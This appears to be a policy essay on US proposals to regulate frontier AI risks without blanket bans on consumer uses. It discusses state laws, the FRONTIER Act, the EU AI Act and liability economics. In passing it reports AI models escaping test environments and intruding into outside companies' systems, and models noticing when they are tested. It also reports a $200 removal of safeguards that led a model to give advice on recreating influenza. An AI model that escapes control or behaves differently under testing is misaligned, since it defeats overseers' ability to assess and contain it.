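# Governing extreme AI risks without blanket rules on consumer uses

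## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some American writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that government should act on the extreme risks of the most capable AI systems but should not put blanket rules on everyday consumer uses, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom, talking to one after a bad week, or riding in a driverless taxi. They want public oversight of the handful of companies whose systems could plausibly contribute to mass death or escape human control. They oppose laws that forbid or heavily burden a whole class of everyday use, partly because they suspect that many such laws shield existing professions from competition. More people argue for one of these positions than for both, and some take the opposite position on both.

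State legislatures are where most of the fighting happens. Their members introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, though Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent part of that year in the White House science office, reckoned in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that only several dozen would really regulate anything. (Hyperdimensional is his newsletter.)

### Models, companies and dangers

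Chatbots run on foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then be used in many different applications. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its day, so the models that qualify change over time. The report listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples for March 2025, but they are no longer frontier models.

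A statute needs a threshold that a court can apply, and legislators have usually set it in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from its data. The usual figure is 10^26 operations, which would take about 3,200 years on one chip performing 10^15 operations a second, or about 116 days on ten thousand such chips running without a pause. Training compute measures effort, which is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding ties 10^26 operations to catastrophic potential. Supporters of the figure wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

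A developer trains a model. A deployer offers an AI system to users, whether or not it built the model. OpenAI is both, since it trains its own models and runs ChatGPT. A clinic that uses OpenAI's model for a symptom checker on its website is only a deployer. The distinction can determine who is liable when something goes wrong. New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make businesses liable when their chatbots give advice that the law reserves for licensed professionals. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the bill covers those who deploy a chatbot but not those who only license the model to them. Frontier laws instead put their duties on developers.

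Extreme risk means a danger of mass death, vast damage or loss of control over an AI system. A model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or break into computer systems on a scale that no human team could manage. Loss of control means that an AI system acts harmfully with no human directly in charge of it. That danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Statutes and bills use the term catastrophic risk, typically defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, as Salib (2025) notes in *For AI Safety Regulation,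 a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Scams, biased decisions and bad advice fall outside these definitions, however common they are.

Occupational licensing laws forbid people to do certain work for others without a government licence. Lawyers, physicians and therapists all need one. Legislators wrote these laws for humans and now have to decide whether a chatbot that answers a legal or medical question is doing work reserved for licence holders. New Hampshire's SB640, one of several state bills listed by the law firm Dechert, would bar AI from any service that requires a licence, which is about the broadest restriction available. It is a blanket rule because it restricts AI by the kind of work, regardless of how well the AI does it. Critics see such rules as guild protectionism, meaning the use of rules, often in the name of safety, to shield members of an occupation from competition.

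Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which allows stricter state laws, or a ceiling, which does not. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI models, would displace new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for those models but generally leave AI deployment and use to the states, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

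### The law that already applies

A state without blanket rules on consumer uses can still apply its existing laws to AI. A company that deceives customers about what its chatbot is may be committing fraud. A company that fails to take reasonable care may owe damages for negligence, and one that sells a defective product may owe them under product liability. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape California's SB 1047, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that companies sometimes imagine nobody can sue them over software. The common law, which judges develop case by case, has no exception for harms caused by computers. California's AB 316 has since closed one possible loophole by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Criminal law also applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention identity fraud and child sexual abuse material, and an essay in Lawfare adds cyberattacks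 and the release of dangerous pathogens.

The Consumer Federation of America tried this route in 2025, leading a coalition that asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The coalition alleged that therapy characters on the platforms impersonated licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Opponents of blanket rules need not defend such conduct. A critic of S7263 grants in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that a chatbot which claims to be a lawyer and invents a bar number is a consumer-protection problem. The complaint against S7263 is that it reaches far beyond impersonation.

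Existing law has gaps. Sara Gerke, in the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*, says the Food and Drug Administration does not review many mental health chatbots because companies market them as "wellness" products. Lawsuits also come only after an injury, which may be soon enough for bad advice about a parking ticket but is too late for an engineered pathogen. This is roughly why the Lawfare essay accepts that government must sometimes step in earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

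Legislators can also regulate consumer uses narrowly without banning them. Utah's HB 452 requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts their advertising and protects users' privacy. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, offers it as the alternative to Illinois's law, which reserves therapy for licensed humans. So the consumer half of the proposal, at least in Rinehart's version, opposes prohibition but leaves room for some new AI law.

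### From SB 1047 to narrower laws

The frontier half of the proposal first became a serious legislative fight in California in 2024, over State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the bill, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment limited it to those whose training compute cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", which meant certain mass-casualty events or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if a breach caused one. Salib calls this light-touch because the companies, not a regulator, would have chosen the precautions.

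Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to a test based on a model's size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system without considering whether AI was being used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

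If taken at face value, this reasoning favors regulating AI by its use over the two-part proposal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was skeptical of it in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He doubted that a broader bill would have been any more likely to be signed, and he could not see how a governor who wanted safety protocols could reject a bill whose main effect was to make developers write, publish and follow them. That description slightly understates SB 1047, which also included a duty of care and the threat of damages. Later California law mostly dropped those parts but kept the published protocols.

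Newsom had meanwhile asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of suitable guardrails. In the resulting California report of 17 June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues base their advice on the phrase "trust but verify". They argue that policy should draw on developers' knowledge, because developers know most about their own systems. Policy should also have developers publish information about their safety practices, and let outsiders check it through independent evaluators, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harms after release. Bommasani and colleagues justify this checking by pointing to tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents recorded climate risks, but they are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

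They also argue that evidence-based policy need not wait for injuries. They observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. New evidence had also appeared in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Still, they want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

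The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) criticized the March draft because it found no evidence that frontier models had made a major difference to the harms in question. It also argued that protection has to be specific to the application, so flight-control software needs aviation rules, and generic rules for models will not provide that protection. Later evidence about what models can do has weakened the first objection, but it does not settle the second, which is about whether the law should target models or their applications.

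Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the experts' recommendations. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* describes it as primarily a transparency bill rather than a liability bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Venable, *State AI Laws Continue Evolving in 2025*, 2025), exactly a year after his veto. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed covers only large developers and the gravest harms. The FRONTIER Act also deals with catastrophic risk, but according to King, it requires basic disclosures from frontier developers of every size and outside audits only from the larger ones.

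### Who argues for which half

Dean Ball comes closest to stating the whole position in one place. In Hyperdimensional in August 2025, he looked at laws of both kinds and found the therapy laws of Illinois and Nevada much more alarming than SB 53 or RAISE. He argued that the therapy laws protect licensed therapists and school staff from technological competition, and will push people's use of chatbots for mental health "into the dark". He thought the frontier bills were technically literate and restrained, and the risks they address "believable enough". But he expected California's incident reports to be too numerous and its audits to decay into box-checking, and he worried that future legislatures would tighten the rules. His support for such bills was also fairly new. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, notes that Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and backed SB 53 after seeing what "reasoning"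 models could do. Ball had already told a Lawfare podcast, however, that publishing safety plans was a good idea.

Zvi argues for both halves of the proposal more forcefully. He considers danger a property of the model itself, so only the developer can prevent a catastrophe. He expects rules on uses to grow into an endless list of petty duties for every deployer while doing nothing about extreme risk. In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), he complained that people worried about extreme risk keep warning against rules on use cases, while the venture capital firm a16z and its allies are the ones asking for them. He is objecting to use-based regulation in general rather than arguing about licensed professions.

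Samuel Hammond is a less clear example. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, which he wrote in 2024, puts "Oversight of AGI labs is prudent" directly before a section calling most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks.) He recommends targeted regulation together with deregulation across most sectors. But in a comment on Hyperdimensional, he explained that he opposes statutory regulation of frontier models and wants only oversight under defence and national-security powers, so he would presumably oppose SB 53.

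Salib supported both SB 1047 and RAISE but considered many AI regulations badly written and misguided. This is close to the full position, though he does not discuss therapy or legal advice. He also observed that several people who accepted frontier regulation in principle, including Ball at the time, kept opposing the bills that would put it into effect. He thought their complaints about vague terms and overstretched enforcers were fair but would count against almost any law.

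Other sources can be cited for only one half of the proposal. Bommasani and colleagues wrote mainly about frontier models and endorsed no bill. King supports the FRONTIER Act, but a similar law would leave states free to pass the blanket rules that the consumer half opposes. On the consumer side, Rinehart criticises Illinois's therapy law without arguing for frontier rules. The R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* does the same, though it accepts disclosure requirements. Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) criticises S7263.

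Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, takes the opposite position to the proposal. He argues that government should leave model development alone and regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, because the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Some groups want firm rules on both model development and applications. The Consumer Federation of America applauded Illinois for its therapy law. The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns that a federal law that required basic disclosures but stopped states from going further could be as harmful as no regulation.

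## Why extreme risks and everyday uses might need different rules

American law mostly lets companies sell a product without asking permission, and makes them pay if it hurts someone. People who want separate rules for extreme risks think this approach works tolerably well for a symptom checker and badly for a model that could help start a pandemic. Their argument has four premises, about who bears the harm, whether anyone can undo it, whether courts can compensate the victims, and whether society can learn from smaller failures first.

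Someone who takes bad advice from a chatbot chose to use it and can stop, and a company whose product keeps failing people will lose customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls harms to a company's own customers product accidents, and argues that market pressure helps prevent them, in addition to the fear of lawsuits. The victims of an engineered pathogen may never have used the product, so they couldn't pressure the company by switching to a competitor. The distinction isn't entirely clear, because everyday uses can also harm people who didn't choose them, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi.

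The second premise is also a matter of degree. A company can fix a model that misreads rashes, but it can't recall a virus once it has spread. A death after bad medical advice is just as permanent for the family, so the premise has to be about society as a whole, which can recover from individual tragedies but might not recover from an extreme one. Compensation has similar limits, since a court can't make a company pay more than it has or pay victims who have died.

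Everyday products fail early and often, so lawmakers can learn from them. Doctors and journalists notice patterns in the failures, and a legislature can then write a rule against a specific one. Extreme risks might not produce clear evidence until a catastrophe happens.

Even if all four premises hold, they only show that extreme risks need rules in advance. The case against blanket rules on consumer uses also requires that such rules do more harm than they prevent. A ban on a class of uses takes the benefits away from everyone who would have gained from them, whereas frontier rules fall on five to ten American firms, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. Whether a ban does more harm than it prevents depends on the facts of each field, so no general argument can settle it.

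### A worked example of liability

Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm that it couldn't fully compensate. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a safety measure that halves the chance reduces the expected harm by $500 million. But the company can pay at most $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million, and the measure saves it only $10 million. If the measure costs $50 million, a company that considers only its own liability will skip it.

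Now suppose the same company sells an everyday product that causes a thousand injuries costing $1 million each. The total is again $1 billion, but this time the company can pay all of it. Halving the injuries would save it $500 million, so it has good reason to buy the $50 million measure even if no regulator requires it.

| Invented example | 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm | A thousand injuries of $1 million |
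|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected liability | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Public saving from halving the risk | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company's saving from halving the risk | $10 million | $500 million |

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. If a company's assets W are smaller than the potential harm H, a precaution that lowers the probability of that harm by d is worth d × H to the public but only d × W to the company. For example, if W is 2% of H, the precaution is worth only 2% as much to the company as to the public.

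The example assumes that victims sue and can prove what caused their injuries. If only 2 in 100 injured people sued and won, halving the injuries would save the company $10 million, the same weak incentive as in the catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points to healthcare, where it can be hard to attribute an injury to an AI system even when a human directly supervises it. A policy that relies on courts for everyday harms should therefore give victims access to records and have public enforcers sue when individuals do not.

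Real frontier developers can be much richer than the invented company. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. If that were all it could lose, halving the chance of the catastrophe would save it about $65 million, only 13% of the public's gain. But shareholders could also lose the rest of the company's value, and Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* gives a possible valuation of about $2 trillion. If the catastrophe wiped that out, halving the risk would be worth $1 billion to the owners, twice what it is worth to the public. So judgment-proofness alone is a weak reason to regulate the richest developers, at least for a trillion-dollar accident that everyone would trace back to them. The public would again have more to gain than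 the owners if the accident cost $10 trillion, or if the owners expected to escape blame.

Trout also came to doubt, to what he says was his own surprise, that the main problem is judgment-proofness, meaning that companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause. He tested companies against a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could plainly pay it, but many of the AI start-ups of mid-2025 could not. Yet he doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that rivals benefit from a company's safety research without sharing the cost. He finds these distortions mostly where accidents would be catastrophic,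 and far less evidence of them where accidents are small and frequent. This largely supports the case for separate rules. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and he recommends compulsory insurance, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

Insurance could in principle cover damages a developer cannot pay, but there may not be enough of it. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, barely more than the hypothetical catastrophe would cost. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and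 Anthropic could use investor funds*.

### Is the danger real enough to act on now?

None of this would justify a new law if extreme risks were far-fetched. The largest public experiment on biological risk gives skeptics some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the frontier models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety filters turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, without instructions or a teacher, on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

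Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One of the available models, o3, had beaten most expert virologists on a written test, so a model's high test score was evidently not enough to give beginners a virologist's lab skills.

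But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate. The models used are now well over a year old, and the trial did not test trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong.

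The trial weakens the claim that that summer's models could enable a beginner to cause a pandemic, and so weakens the case for heavy restrictions based on that claim. It also supports testing and disclosure, because written tests turned out to be a poor predictor of what people could do in a laboratory.

The evidence on hacking and loss of control is more direct. Besides the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into real organizations' systems. It also lists a Meta model that hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. These intrusions fell far short of mass death or a billion dollars in damage, but no human had ordered them, and the victims were outside organizations.

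Loss of control did give small warnings to learn from before any large disaster, so it differs less from consumer products than supporters of separate rules sometimes suggest. But the public could learn from these failures only because the companies disclosed them. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic also concedes in its share filing that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can assess their safety. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a series of taxi rides without incident.

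### Regulating uses and leaving models alone

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) accepts that AI might become very dangerous, but he would regulate its applications and not model development. He argues that the only way to prevent misuse of a general-purpose model is to withhold the model itself and offer people a restricted service instead. He warns that a few companies would then hold the full version of what may be the most powerful technology in history, and everyone who wants power would try to join them, rob them or take them over. Howard would also protect sensitive equipment such as DNA printers and require disclosure when someone connects AI to critical infrastructure.

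Howard's worry about concentrated power is serious, but it applies mainly to licensing, the proposal he was answering. A requirement to publish a safety plan leaves anyone free to build a model. His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them is weaker, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but the user is then the developer, so regulating that use means regulating frontier development.

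Rules on uses also need someone to enforce them against, such as a clinic or a bank with a compliance department. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to strip the safeguards from a Meta model, which then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. A terrorist who does this at home has no compliance department, and his conduct is already a crime, so one more rule on his use of AI would add little. Arbel and colleagues do note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon, which fits what Hong and colleagues later found.

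Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend rules aimed at uses and impacts, along the whole chain of people and institutions through which a harm passes. They observe that one model might screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and that these uses have almost no risks in common. A rule for the model can't account for the details that make each use risky. It relies instead on technical properties such as size and computing power, which predict harm poorly, so it covers many uses superficially.

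This seems right for hiring or lending, and supporters of separate rules can accept most of it. It is less convincing for extreme risks, where, as *Catastrophic Liability* argues, the dangerous ability belongs to the model regardless of its intended use. Rules on uses also don't necessarily leave developers freer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules often cost developers more than rules on models, because compliance costs deter businesses from adopting AI and developers then lose customers. They would rather regulate the large companies than either models or uses.

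### Regulating both, as the European Union does

The EU AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and particular uses. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work. It sets requirements for "high-risk" uses rather than banning them, unlike the kind of blanket prohibition that American critics attack in Illinois.

The EU AI Act's rules have taken effect at different times. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies must also now tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

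The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

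The Act's duties on models took effect on time, while its duties on uses were delayed. This gives supporters of separate rules some evidence, but it is thin. Writing a summary of training data is easier than showing that a hiring system is fair, and a late rule may still be worth having. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay solves nothing. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes more cosmetic than real.

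### Adding nothing

Some people would add no AI law for either extreme risks or everyday uses, and would rely on existing law and commercial self-interest. Replying to commenters on his essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that companies look further ahead than politicians. A retiring farmer will not exhaust his soil, even though he won't need it next year, because that would lower the price of the farm. An elected official near the end of a term has no such asset to sell. The owners of a $2 trillion company do, so they have reason to fear a catastrophe.

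This logic assumes that buyers can see the damage to the soil, but investors cannot easily see inside a frontier model. It also does not address a race in which each company expects a rival to take the risk anyway. Tabarrok grants that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but asks whether government would improve them.

Two of the commenters disagree about the risks of regulating AI. Richard Ngo fears that strong regulation could itself cause a disaster, either through totalitarian control or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, agrees that regulation often misfires but thinks that leaving the most advanced AI unregulated is more dangerous. At a minimum, he wants companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. Ngo's concern applies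 much less to a reporting requirement than to a government takeover of research, so the exchange supports light rules for frontier AI over heavy rules or none.

### Banning or pausing frontier development

Others think disclosure is far too weak. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the law would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

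Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but President Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight.

If the four premises are true and the danger is near, they support a pause more than they support a duty to publish documents, since a published plan would be no help after an irreversible disaster. The counterargument is that a pause would also delay AI's benefits. Matthew Barnett, another of Tabarrok's commenters, offers a rough estimate. About 0.7% of people die each year, so if advanced AI would soon prevent most deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage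 points to be worth it for people alive today. The assumption about AI is optimistic, and Kokotajlo thought a well-timed pause would easily reduce the risk by more than that. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a year of delay would help.

A ban also affects consumer uses, because the model that answers a medical question is often the same one that a frontier law covers. The first part of the bill's definition is broad enough that a court might have to decide whether products already on sale meet it. The scope of that definition therefore matters to anyone who wants strict rules on extreme risks and freedom for everyday uses.

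Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). They want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

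The suit challenges the idea that courts can act only after an injury, since an injunction works in advance. In its own case against OpenAI, Florida similarly asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion is pending, but after Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Lawsuits may therefore have more influence before a disaster than the liability example implies. Still, a judge who granted the nonprofits' request would have to define "more capable" and keep checking it for years, work that legislatures usually give to an agency.

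### When small harms add up

Perhaps the hardest objection is that everyday harms can add up to extreme ones. If a chatbot with a billion users gave bad advice that cost each of them one dollar, the total would be $1 billion, the amount of damage that many bills treat as catastrophic. If it gave each user a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year, about a thousand people would die. Arbel and colleagues worry about such widespread harms, including discrimination, fraud that erodes trust, lost privacy, unemployment and damage to democracy. They conclude that the law should regulate AI as a technology, from development onward, and take a precautionary approach to these harms as well as to existential risk.

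The usual reply is that a large total number of deaths does not make a risk extreme. A thousand separate deaths are terrible, but they happen one after another, and the first fifty can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or a new rule that prevents many of the rest. The company can also pay damages for them. Benefits add up across users too, so if the chatbot saves two thousand people by sending them to hospital in time, a ban would cause more deaths than it prevented.

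This works for injuries that people notice and can trace, but not so well for the one-dollar loss, which hardly anyone would sue over alone, or for a loss of public trust, which has no obvious plaintiff. Many people can also be harmed at once, because an update to a popular model can change its behavior for all its users overnight. A fault could reach millions of people before anyone has counted the first fifty cases.

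The reply fails when nobody sees the harm, nobody can sue over it, or it spreads too fast to correct. Legislators can deal with these problems directly, by requiring companies to report injuries, letting public officials sue on behalf of many people with small losses, or making companies release large updates in stages. A ban on chatbots that give medical advice would also stop the harm, but it would stop the good advice too.

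## Which developers and which dangers the rules cover

American frontier laws apply to a company only once it starts to train a very large model, and most of the duties they impose concern a short list of disasters. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, with nearly identical limits. The FRONTIER Act uses most of their wording but classifies companies differently.

### Training compute

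All four texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations and apply it only to foundation models, so software that only reads X-rays is exempt no matter how much computing power went into it. Under California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, meaning further training that changes how the model behaves.

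A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so it can't avoid the law by postponing the release. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds two limits. It exempts academic research at the state's universities, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The second limit probably exempts none of the leading companies, since they all have customers there.

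### Revenue and development spending

A compute test alone would treat a start-up that trains one big model the same as Google. The three states therefore reserve their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That total includes revenue unrelated to AI. It also includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get under the threshold by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

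The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 originally applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, which Illinois also adopted in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds in the three laws materially identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* treats the laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models across the country.

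The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader proposal. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered research funding, cybersecurity and teacher training. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two representatives split it up. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk as H.R. 9925 on 23 July.

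The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts AI developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large one, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that each tier carries all the duties of the tier below. The lowest tier must make basic disclosures, and the highest must also have an outside party judge its safety practices.

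Spread over three years, $50 million is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' threshold. Almost any company that sells a successful product will pass $17 million a year, so the spending test is mainly what keeps companies out of the middle tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defends this choice in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), arguing that tying coverage to large development budgets leaves smaller innovators free to build.

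Trahan outlined a redraft on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text had not been released ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The thresholds given here come from the July bill.

### Which disasters count

Lawmakers also had to decide the likelihood, size and kind of disaster a developer must worry about. The texts require a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm, but they give no percentage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the first version of RAISE was stricter, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A pandemic with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening is not probable, but the risk could well be material, so the current wording suits extreme risks better.

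The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, applies to a single incident, so three separate incidents that each killed 40 people would not qualify. Falling share prices don't count as property damage, so a market panic that wiped out $50 billion in stock value and did no other harm would not qualify either.

The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like both a cyberattack and an escape from control, but it did far too little damage to qualify.

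The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the first cause. It also replaces the states' "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available", so even mediocre help counts if nobody could have found it elsewhere. It is less clear whether coaching a beginner through published laboratory methods would count, since the methods are public but the coaching isn't. A court might have to decide.

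All four texts exclude information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A rival developer's chatbot does not count as such a source. The texts also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm.

These definitions leave out nearly every harm from everyday uses. A chatbot that costs a billion users one dollar each, for example, has not caused any listed incident. But the definitions also seem to leave out some very large accidents. If a frontier model running a city's water treatment poisoned 200 people by mistake, it would not have helped with a weapon, evaded anyone's control, or done anything that amounts to murder or assault. Lawyers could try to stretch one of the listed causes to cover the accident.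 Otherwise, the victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
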